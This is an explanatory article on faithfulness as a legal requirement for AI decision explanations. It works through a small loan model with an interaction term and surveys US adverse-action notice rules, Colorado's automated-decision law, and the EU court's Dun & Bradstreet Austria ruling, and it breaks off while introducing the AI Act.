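# Faithfulness as a legal requirement for AI explanations, and the approximate methods used to meet it

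## What a faithful explanation is, with a loan model as the example

In AI, faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what a model does for a given input. It matters most where people have a right to know the reasons for a decision. In the United States, a lender that refuses an applicant must state the principal reasons, and some lenders now use machine-learning models to make these decisions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the rules behind this duty call for faithful explanations, meaning that the stated reasons must be the ones the model's decision was based on.

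A faithful explanation is hard to produce because many models are too complicated for anyone to find the reasons for a decision by inspecting them. Lenders can instead use separate methods that compute an explanation afterwards, but the most widely used of these only approximate how the model behaves for cases close to the one being explained. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for financial regulators, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) warn that such explanations may misrepresent the model's decision and still look plausible.

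### Models, scores and thresholds

Here, a model is a procedure that turns data about a case into an estimate. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) uses the word a little more narrowly, for complex quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory, and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. It also describes models as simplified representations of relationships in the world. A model can therefore work as designed and still be wrong about a particular borrower.

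A model's input features are the data that go into it. For a loan, these might include the length of the applicant's credit history, past missed payments, and utilisation, which is the share of the available card limit that the applicant is using. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2022) describe how a bank typically builds a model from such features. The bank takes the records of past customers, which show their features at the time of application and whether they defaulted (failed to repay) over some later period. It then fits a formula that estimates the probability of default from the features. For a new applicant, the bank computes this probability and declines the application if the probability is above a threshold chosen in advance. Otherwise, it approves the application. Nair and colleagues add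 that the real process is usually messier, and that a person guided by the model's result may make the final decision.

The formula often uses log-odds instead of probability. If p is the probability of default, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, and a probability of 10%, or odds of one to nine, corresponds to log-odds of −2.197. Log-odds of s convert back to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s). Log-odds are useful because effects can simply be added. Adding 3 to the log-odds multiplies any applicant's odds by about 20, but it moves the probability from 1.8% to 27% for one applicant and from 82% to 99% for another.

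Below, "score" means the log-odds of default, so a high score is bad for the applicant. Consumer credit scores run the other way. For example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a United States regulator, publishes a sample refusal letter, *Sample Form C-3* (2022). In it, the lender tells the applicant that the application earned too few points, and explains in plain words that the points come from analyses of the repayment histories of large numbers of customers.

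### Opaque models and the main forms of explanation

An opaque model, or black box, is one whose workings people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the formula may be too complicated for any human to understand, or its owner may keep it secret. An interpretable model is simple enough that its own calculation serves as the explanation. The usual example is a short decision tree, whose branches a reader can follow from the applicant's data to the result. Rudin doubts that a single definition of "interpretable" is possible, because what makes a model usable varies by field.

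The alternative for an opaque model is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the model has been trained. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues note in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a report from the United States standards institute NIST, that many such methods need no knowledge of the model's inner workings. These methods only require feeding the model chosen inputs and observing the outputs. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, and a local explanation concerns a single decision or a small group of them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that developers, validators and regulators mostly want global explanations, while a customer asking about a credit decision wants a local one.

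The main forms of explanation are these:

- A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complex one and read in its place. The popular method LIME fits a surrogate to the model's outputs near one case.
- A feature attribution is a list of numbers for how much each input contributed to one output. SHAP, another popular method, obtains the numbers from Shapley values, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory.
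- A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input for which the model would decide differently, as when a lender tells an applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan.
- A sufficient reason is a smallest set of input values that fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are.
- An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because a reader can go through its calculation directly.
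- A written explanation gives reasons in ordinary prose, and nowadays a language model may be its author.

These forms of explanation give different information. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes an attribution as grading every feature. Other methods identify a set of features that is enough to change the output or to preserve it. Two explanations of the same decision can therefore look different without either being wrong.

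### Faithfulness and its neighbours

The standard discussion of faithfulness is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) about language-processing systems. They define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They trace the term to a 1985 paper and list several other names for the same idea, of which "fidelity" is probably the most common. Phillips and colleagues call it "explanation accuracy".

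Jacovi and Goldberg mainly want to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. Suppose a developer trains a text generator on human-written explanations and attaches it to a model. The generator will produce sentences that people find convincing, but nothing ensures that those sentences reflect the model's calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects how the model made the prediction. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

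Asking people whether an explanation seems right cannot test its faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations help people make better decisions does not test it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words, and their performance would improve, even though those words had no bearing on the model's output.

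Faithfulness is also separate from the model's accuracy. Phillips and colleagues distinguish whether a system's decision is correct from whether the explanation correctly describes how the system reached it. A model might assign a high default probability to someone who would have repaid the loan, and a faithful explanation would be useful because it would show where the mistake came from.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes explaining a model from explaining the world. An applicant refused a loan wants to know about the bank's particular model, so the explanation should give weight only to features that the model uses. A cancer biologist who fits a model to gene measurements cares little about that model and wants to know which genes matter in the body. To test the biologist's case, Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from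 leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a model that tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. An attribution that spread credit across correlated genes, including ones the model ignored, recovered more of the true 40 than one confined to the genes in the model, even though it was less faithful to the model.

Rudin describes how this confusion can do damage. Many models that predict rearrest use age and criminal record but not race, though both features are correlated with race in the available data. Someone could fit a simple rule based on race that reproduces most of the model's predictions, and present it as the explanation. The rule would summarise the outputs fairly but misdescribe how the model calculates them. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this error with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that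 American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the tool's scores and concluded that the tool depended on race. According to Rudin, the tool may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal record.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of language models, proposes a test in which an explanation counts as faithful if seeing it helps people predict the model's outputs for similar cases. The race rule predicts well for typical defendants, but it fails when the observer changes a defendant's race and keeps age and record the same, because the rule then predicts a different output and the model returns the same one. So the test seems sound, provided that the similar cases include some in which correlated features vary separately.

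Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation that approximates a model loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which the two disagree. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given use. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and their indirect tests can lead to different conclusions.

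### The loan model

One way around this difficulty is to use a model so small that its behaviour is fully known. The one below has four input features, each a yes/no factor that equals 1 if it applies to the applicant and 0 if it does not:

- H: short credit history
- U: high card utilisation
- D: past delinquency, meaning payments missed or seriously late
- Q: many recent inquiries, meaning that lenders have often checked the applicant's credit file of late

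The log-odds of default are

s = −8 + 4HU + 3D + 2.5Q

and the lender refuses when the probability of default is above 10%, that is, when s is above −2.197. The three effect sizes come from an example by Shanklin and colleagues. The constant of −8 and the threshold are additions that turn their example into a complete decision rule.

The term 4HU is an interaction. It adds 4 only when the applicant has both a short history and high utilisation. Without it, explaining the score would be trivial, because in a model that only adds up separate effects, each feature's contribution is its own term, as Nair and colleagues show. A single interaction makes the contributions ambiguous, because the 4 points belong to history and utilisation jointly and nothing in the formula determines how to divide them.

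The applicant has all four factors. The score is −8 + 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 1.5, which corresponds to a default probability of 82%, so the lender refuses the loan. To see each factor's effect in this case, one can change its value from 1 to 0 and leave the rest of the application unchanged.

| Factors cleared | Score (log-odds) | Default probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 82% | Refused |
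| H (short history) | −2.5 | 7.6% | Approved |
| U (high utilisation) | −2.5 | 7.6% | Approved |
| D (delinquency) | −1.5 | 18% | Refused |
| Q (inquiries) | −1.0 | 27% | Refused |
| D and Q together | −4.0 | 1.8% | Approved |

The applicant's score is about 3.7 points above the threshold. Clearing either H or U removes their whole interaction and lowers the score by 4 points, just enough to reverse the refusal. Clearing both lowers it no further. Clearing D lowers the score by 3 points and clearing Q lowers it by 2.5, so neither reverses the refusal alone, but clearing both does.

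Four yes/no factors allow sixteen kinds of applicant. The lender refuses only the three that have both a short history and high utilisation, plus a delinquency, many inquiries, or both. This rule describes the decisions completely and exactly, which makes unfaithful explanations easy to spot. For example, it is false that a short history counts against any applicant, because in this model a short history adds nothing to the score when utilisation is low. A loan officer might well accept that explanation anyway, because it sounds sensible.

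A refusal notice leaves little room for such detail. The sample checklist in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* consists of short phrases such as "Temporary or irregular employment", with no numbers and no way to indicate that two factors count only as a pair. Suppose the lender can list two of the four factors. There is a strong case for history and utilisation, since the lender would have approved the application if either had been absent. But delinquency and inquiries each raise the score whatever else is in the file, which is not true of history or utilisation. The lender could also take one factor from each pair, such as utilisation, whose absence would have reversed the decision, and delinquency, which raises the score more than inquiries do. All four factors went into the score, so none of these notices would contain an invented reason, but the lender would still have to decide which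 two to name.

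## What United States law requires of credit and other decisions

How a lender should choose among such factors is partly a legal question. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Shanklin and colleagues trace the duty to give reasons to amendments of 1976. Regulation B, which implements the Act, and the CFPB's official comments on it contain the details. A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), adds disclosures about credit reports and credit scores. Some states have begun to write their own rules for other decisions, such as hiring and renting, and Colorado's take effect on January 1, 2027.

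The credit rules fit scorecards best. A scorecard, a type of model long familiar to lenders, gives the applicant points for each factor and adds them up. Much of the difficulty described below comes from applying the same rules to models that combine factors in more complex ways.

### When a lender owes reasons

The duty arises when a lender takes "adverse action", which includes refusing credit, refusing to raise the limit on an existing account, and making some unfavourable changes to an account. A lender can take adverse action even if the consumer has only made an enquiry. Suppose someone asks whether they could get a mortgage, and the lender looks at their file and replies that it would not approve one because of a past bankruptcy. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notice rules, treats this reply as the denial of an application, so the lender must give a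 notice.

The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of obtaining all the information it normally considers. It can include the reasons in the notice or tell the applicant about the right to request them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

A lender can refuse an application as incomplete if it lacks the data to decide. If some information is missing but the lender has enough to decide and then refuses, it must give the specific reasons, and "incomplete application" cannot be one of them.

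### What the notice must contain

Section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B requires the statement of reasons to be specific and to give the principal reasons for the action. It is not enough for a lender to cite its internal policies or tell the applicant that the score was too low. In the loan example, a notice that the applicant's estimated risk of default was above 10% would therefore be true but insufficient.

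Official comment 2 on this paragraph adds the requirement that matters most for faithfulness, which is that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Comment 4 applies this to scoring systems. The lender may name only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must give the actual reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with the CFPB's example, "age of automobile".

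The comments otherwise require little. Under Comment 3, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The regulation sets no number of reasons, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. The loan applicant might receive a notice that lists only credit history, card utilisation, delinquency and inquiries. Every item would be accurate, but the applicant would not learn that lower utilisation alone would have secured the loan.

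Many lenders combine a model with human judgement, and the comments require their reasons to come from the stage that the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses credit, the lender must give the factors that the officer reviewed, even if the model had scored the same factors. If the score falls in a middle band and an officer makes the final decision to refuse, the reasons must come from both stages. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic denial, the lender must name that fact. These rules suggest that an explanation must reflect how the decision was made, not just sound reasonable.

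The FCRA separately requires a lender that relied on outside information, such as a credit report, to tell the applicant so. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or up to five if the number of inquiries is one of them. The CFPB's comments specify that disclosing these factors does not satisfy ECOA. The factors explain the credit score, whereas ECOA requires an explanation of the lender's decision. An applicant's score might be low mainly because of high card utilisation, while the lender refused because the applicant had just changed jobs. Both explanations could be faithful, the first to how the score was calculated and the second to how the lender decided.

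### Why the reasons need to be the real ones

Shanklin and colleagues find three purposes for the notices in the legislative history and later commentary. The first is to deter discrimination, which Congress expected to happen less if lenders had to explain their decisions. This can work only if the explanations are true. Otherwise, a lender could refuse someone because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, and report a harmless reason. Shanklin and colleagues note that this deterrent mainly addresses disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of such a characteristic.

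Another purpose is to teach applicants where they fell short. If a notice gave the loan applicant's income as the reason for refusal, when the loan model does not use income, the applicant might take a second job and be refused again.

The notices should also help people find errors in their records. Suppose the applicant's credit file overstates card utilisation, and the lender would approve the loan if the figure were correct. If the notice mentioned only delinquency and inquiries, the applicant would have no reason to check the utilisation entry. Both stated reasons would be accurate, so whether a notice helps people find errors also depends on which accurate reasons the lender chooses to state.

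These purposes can favour different reasons. A notice meant to deter discrimination should report whatever weighed most in the decision, including factors the applicant cannot change. An applicant who wants to qualify next time would rather hear about high credit utilisation, which a few repayments can lower, than about a short credit history, since that takes time to build.

### How much choice the lender keeps

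In comment 5, the CFPB describes two methods for selecting reasons from a scoring system but requires neither. In both, the lender names the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for that factor. The first method uses the average among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing mark, and the second uses the average among all applicants.

One can apply both methods to the loan model by treating the interaction between history and utilisation as a single factor worth 4 points. Points count against the applicant in this model, so the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant is furthest above the average. The approved applicants closest to the threshold score −2.5. All of them have a delinquency and many inquiries, but none has both a short history and high utilisation. For the second method, we assume that the sixteen kinds of applicant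 are equally common.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, barely approved applicants | Difference | Average, all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short history with high utilisation | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The first method selects only history and utilisation, because the people who barely got a loan had the same delinquencies and inquiries as this applicant. The second method also ranks history and utilisation first, then delinquencies, then inquiries.

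The results become less clear if the lender wants to list history and utilisation separately, as the sample checklist would suggest. It might then assign 2 of the 4 points to each. The first method would still name these two factors. Under the second method, each would be 1.5 points above its average, the same as delinquency, so a notice with two reasons could list any two of the three.

The second method also depends on who else applies. If 60% of applicants had both a short history and high utilisation, and only 10% had a delinquency, the differences would be 1.6 for the pair and 2.7 for delinquency. Delinquency would then become the first reason, although neither the model nor the applicant had changed.

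Shanklin and colleagues nevertheless read the comments as requiring accuracy about the model. They draw on a policy analysis by FinRegLab, a research organisation that has also tested tools for selecting reasons. The wording of the comments strongly supports this reading on the question of which factors a notice may list. If a lender explains its decisions with a surrogate model, and the notice therefore lists a factor that the real model does not use, the notice violates comment 4 however carefully the lender fitted the surrogate.

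The wording gives much less guidance on how to rank factors. A notice that named only delinquency and inquiries would list two factors that the model scored. It would leave out the decisive reasons as judged by the first example method, but the comments allow various methods and do not define "principal". Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the rules do not establish how a joint effect of two factors should influence which one a lender discloses first. Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo have proposed one procedure for deciding this, based on Shapley values.

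So a lender has little freedom over which factors may appear in a notice but a good deal over which come first. This freedom probably did limited harm with scorecards, because two methods might rank the factors differently but would agree on how many points the applicant lost on each. In a model with interactions, the methods may also disagree about how much each factor lowered the score. The lender in the example could avoid the problem by naming all four factors, but a lender whose model has hundreds of inputs cannot name them all.

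### Guidance on complex models, and its withdrawal

Some lenders wondered whether the duty still applied if their models were too complex for them to identify the reasons. The CFPB answered in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that it applies in full. CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (2022) reported that the Bureau would not accept the excuse that a technology was "too complicated, too opaque in its decision-making, or too new". Elizabeth Sullivan of the Credit Union National Association, a trade group, responded that few credit unions relied exclusively on such algorithms.

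Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) reports that, under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), a lender using AI in many circumstances cannot just tick the closest item on the sample checklist if that item does not accurately or specifically identify the reason. Paragraph 4 of Regulation B's Appendix C already provided that a lender fails to meet the notice requirement if it simply ticks a listed reason that was not a factor it used.

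The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with other guidance, for a total of 67 documents. Shanklin and colleagues point out that this did not affect the statute or the official comments. The circulars had said plainly that opacity is no excuse. Even without them, the comments require accurate reasons from anyone who uses a scoring system, with no exception for opaque ones.

In April 2026 the CFPB made a larger change to Regulation B itself. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule eliminates the "effects test", narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special-purpose credit programmes. The effects test, also called disparate impact, allowed a finding of discrimination when a neutral-looking practice harmed a protected group more than others, even if the lender didn't intend it. The rule, which took effect on July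 21, 2026, kept the notice duty and the ban on disparate treatment. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three co-plaintiffs are challenging it in court (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026).

The notices arguably matter more without the effects test. A regulator applying that test could start from the pattern of refusals, but to show disparate treatment it needs evidence of why the lender acted as it did, and the reasons stated in the notices are some of the first evidence available. If those reasons come from an unfaithful explanation method, they may mislead investigators even when the lender has acted in good faith.

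Regulators have penalised false reasons given by people. In November 2023 the CFPB ordered Citibank to pay $25.9 million for discriminating against credit card applicants whom its employees took to be Armenian American, and found that employees had lied to applicants about why they were refused. A case about reasons computed from a model could be much harder to prove. The regulator would first have to establish the model's principal reasons, and the lender could reply that the comments do not prescribe a method for selecting them. The clearest case would be a notice that named a factor the model never used.

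### Model-risk guidance for banks

Banks also answer to supervisors for how they manage their models. The Federal Reserve set out its expectations in a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, and revised them in 2026 in the guidance whose definition of a model appears above. The 2011 letter asked banks to check that a model is conceptually sound, monitor its performance, and have competent people who did not build it challenge its assumptions. This supervision is meant to protect banks from relying on bad models, and it gives applicants no right to an explanation.

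It may still bear on faithfulness indirectly. A bank could reasonably decide that its software for computing refusal reasons meets the 2026 definition of a model. That would give the bank a reason to validate the explanations separately from the credit model, since the software can misreport how the credit model works even when that model predicts defaults well.

### Colorado's law on automated decisions

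Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, covers education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services, with exemptions for some insurers and health-care organisations. It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect, and it applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

The law applies if a system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. If the result is adverse, the organisation using the system has 30 days to provide:

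- a plain-language description of the decision and of the role the system played in it;
- instructions for requesting further information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used;
- an explanation of the person's rights to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision, the latter only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

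Describing the system's role tells an applicant less than giving the principal reasons would. If a landlord used something like the loan model to screen tenants, the landlord could describe its role by writing that an automated system had scored the application and that the score had settled the matter. The applicant would learn nothing about the four factors. If the applicant asked for more information, they might learn that the system used credit-file data, but not which entries counted. The statute uses the phrase "principal factors" in its definition of human review, which requires the reviewer to have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, but the law gives the affected person no corresponding right.

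California's regulations, which take effect on the same day, require something closer to an explanation. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes a right to learn how a system processed a person's information to generate its output, including the parameters and the output. The regulations cover only businesses above certain size or data-use thresholds, and only systems that substantially replace human decision-making. Colorado's law also covers tools that guide or assist a decision.

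Colorado's Attorney General must adopt rules to implement the statute, and the first draft is considerably stricter than the statute. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), filed in August, would require the notice to state the principal reasons specifically and accurately. An organisation that could not accurately explain the principal reasons its system influenced the decision would be in breach. This closely resembles the CFPB's position in its 2022 circular, but extends it to employers, landlords and schools.

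The August draft is stricter than Regulation B in places. If a principal reason was an inference about the person, the organisation would have to identify both the inference and the data behind it. In one example, an employer rejects a job applicant because of socioeconomic status, which it inferred from employment history and location. The notice would have to disclose the inference as well as those two items. If a principal reason was a risk score, the notice would have to give the score and the underlying data. By comparison, a lender writing a federal notice need not explain how a factor worked against the applicant.

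It is debatable whether the statute supports a duty to give principal reasons. The legislature told the Attorney General to "clarify and implement" the disclosure requirements. It suggested topics such as how to describe the system's role, but did not mention reasons. But it also declared that consumers should receive meaningful and understandable information about these decisions, and a description of the system's role alone may not provide that.

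The statute and the August draft treat lenders slightly differently. Under the statute, a federal credit notice is enough if it also satisfies Colorado's requirements, and the lender may add a brief statement that it used an automated system. Under the draft, a lender that sends an ECOA notice would only have to add the information about the system and the person's rights. In either case, federal law still governs the reasons given for refusing a loan, with the latitude that comment 5 allows. The draft's requirement of principal reasons would matter most where no federal notice is due, as when an employer relies on its own performance scores to refuse a promotion.

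The Department issued an interim draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that several provisions went beyond the statute. Crenshaw objected to giving people their final scores on request, because someone might use them to reverse-engineer a proprietary model. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that groups from banking and other industries also feared conflicts with existing laws and found the timetable too short. The privacy organisation EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. In a written comment published by Contestability as *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill asked for reasons specific to each decision, because people need to know why a decision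 was made before they can usefully ask a human to reconsider it. Final rules are due by January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

Enforcement will probably be lenient at first. Only the Attorney General can enforce the disclosure duties, and the law gives individuals no new right to sue. Until 2030, an organisation generally has 60 days to correct a violation that the Attorney General considers curable, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. According to Crenshaw, the Department has also written that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust. An employer or landlord that unknowingly relied on an unfaithful explanation method would probably not be an early target.

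## What European law and rules in other sectors require

The American duty to give reasons falls mainly on lenders, whereas European Union law gives rights to anyone subject to certain automated decisions by an organisation, whether about a loan, a job or a phone contract. These rights come mainly from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It requires "meaningful information" but has no equivalent of the American rule that reasons must accurately describe the factors scored. In February 2025, however, the EU's highest court interpreted the GDPR as including such a requirement, in a case where the explanation contradicted the decision.

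### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view, and contest the decision.

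Article 15, the right of access, allows people to ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to learn the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

For years it was unclear whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Only recital 71 explicitly mentions such a right, and it is part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but does not create rights by itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the dispute to a 2017 analysis that denied the right existed. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, describes a split between scholars who saw only a limited right to be informed and those who saw a full right to explanation.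 Some courts took a narrow view, including an appeal court in Amsterdam, which held that a company had to disclose only the general weights of the factors across all cases. Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position.

General weights can be misleading, as the loan model shows. Suppose the sixteen kinds of applicant are equally common, and a factor's general weight is the average rise in the score when that factor changes from 0 to 1. Delinquency then has a weight of 3 and inquiries 2.5. History and utilisation have a weight of only 2 each, because each adds 4 points when the other is present and nothing when it is absent. An applicant who saw these weights would conclude that history and utilisation matter least, even though they were the decisive factors for the applicant in the example.

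A credit agency calculates a score but does not decide whether to lend, while the lender that decides may not know how the agency calculated the score. Each could claim that the duty to explain did not apply to it. According to Górski, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in a December 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA that Article 22 covers the agency's scoring if the lender or other business "draws strongly" on the score.

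### The phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, is the most important ruling on explanations so far. A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found that CK was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more than it had. It had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency because this information was not enough for CK to understand how it had arrived at the score.

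The ruling had no practical effect at first. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had met its obligation, although the agency had provided nothing further since the ruling. CK then took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna. That court appointed an expert, who concluded that the agency had to disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used to form each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
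- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score.

The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency had given CK false information. It showed very good credit standing, but the profile that led to the refusal treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The court reasoned that a right of access would be useless if people could not verify the answers, because any company could then supply incorrect information. It therefore asked the CJEU whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can determine that the decision was based on it. This is very close to asking whether the law requires faithful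 explanations and evidence that they are faithful.

### What the Court decided

The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", whose sense differs between the official translations. The Dutch and Portuguese versions suggest that the information should be useful, the Romanian that it should be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish that it should be important. The English and German words can mean either that it is easy to understand or that it has some value. The Court treated all these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the information. People cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, so in paragraph 57 the Court recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result.

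Under paragraph 58, this right requires the organisation to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the specific result. This seems to contradict the view that general weights are enough, since they do not explain one person's result.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the requirement by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59). The organisation should find a simple way to convey the rationale or the criteria it relied on (60). People must be able to understand which of their personal data it used, and it cannot avoid the duty by pointing to the complexity of its system (61). The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand how the organisation used their data. The press release is not binding, but this addition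 makes sense because a list of data would hardly explain a procedure.

In paragraph 62 the Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. In the loan example, the lender could write that it would have approved the application if the applicant's card utilisation had been low. This counterfactual explanation is short, contains no formula, and is true of the model, but it omits the delinquency and the inquiries, both of which raised the score. The Court did not discuss how many such statements an organisation must give, or which ones.

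Paragraphs 64 and 65 deal with the contradiction between the two profiles. The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the facts to national courts, so it did not decide whether the agency had given CK false information. If the agency had withheld the profile it made for the phone operator, CK could obtain that profile under her right of access. If the two profiles differed, the agency would have to explain the difference, including the procedure and principles that produced the "actual" result.

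This is the clearest support for faithfulness in EU law. A company does not meet its duty if it describes a different calculation from the one behind the decision, even if the description is clear. Suppose the lender in the loan example told the applicant that it gave all four factors equal weight. The applicant might wait for the old inquiries to drop off the credit file, apply again and be refused again.

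The judgment sets no standard for how closely an explanation must match the real model, so its effect on explanations that are only slightly wrong is less clear. The two profiles in CK's case led to opposite conclusions, whereas a surrogate model might match the real one for most applicants and misstate the importance of a few factors. If the surrogate led a lender to cite a factor that the real model does not use, the lender would be describing a principle it had not applied. But a court might accept an explanation that merely reversed the second and third most important factors.

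### Trade secrets and checking the explanation

The Court also did not directly answer the question about verification. In paragraph 63 it confirmed that people may check whether their personal data are correct, which is different from checking whether an explanation of the model is correct. Its final answer, in paragraph 66, requires the organisation to explain what it actually did but does not mention any way to test that explanation. The expert's list would have let CK recalculate her own score, but the Court's requirements would not, because an organisation can meet them without disclosing the formula.

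The judgment's section on trade secrets partly makes up for this. An organisation that considers some of the information a trade secret, or cannot disclose it without revealing other people's data, must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that a country may not fix the outcome in advance by law, as Austria had done by generally denying access that would compromise a trade secret.

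An authority that has the formula could also compare it with the explanation. The Vienna court had asked about this, but the CJEU described the procedure only as a way to decide on access. Authorities may not need the ruling to do this, because Article 58 of the GDPR already lets them obtain any information they need for their tasks. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, notes that consumers still have no direct right to information that an agency considers secret. But it describes the ruling as a first step, because agencies had long refused to disclose how they weigh different data.

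### The new rules for consumer credit

The GDPR's right applies only to fully automated decisions. A lender could try to avoid it by having an employee make the final decision, though after the SCHUFA ruling this will not work if the employee relies heavily on the score. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive sets a lower threshold. Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, and it lets the consumer request a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures* gives November 20, 2026 as the directive's implementation date.

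This wording, like the GDPR's, does not mention accuracy. Górski considers the GDPR an important guide to what the directive requires because their language is so similar. If courts agree, the "logic" that a lender must explain will be the logic it actually applied.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems by risk. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 13 and 86 of the Act are particularly relevant to explanations.

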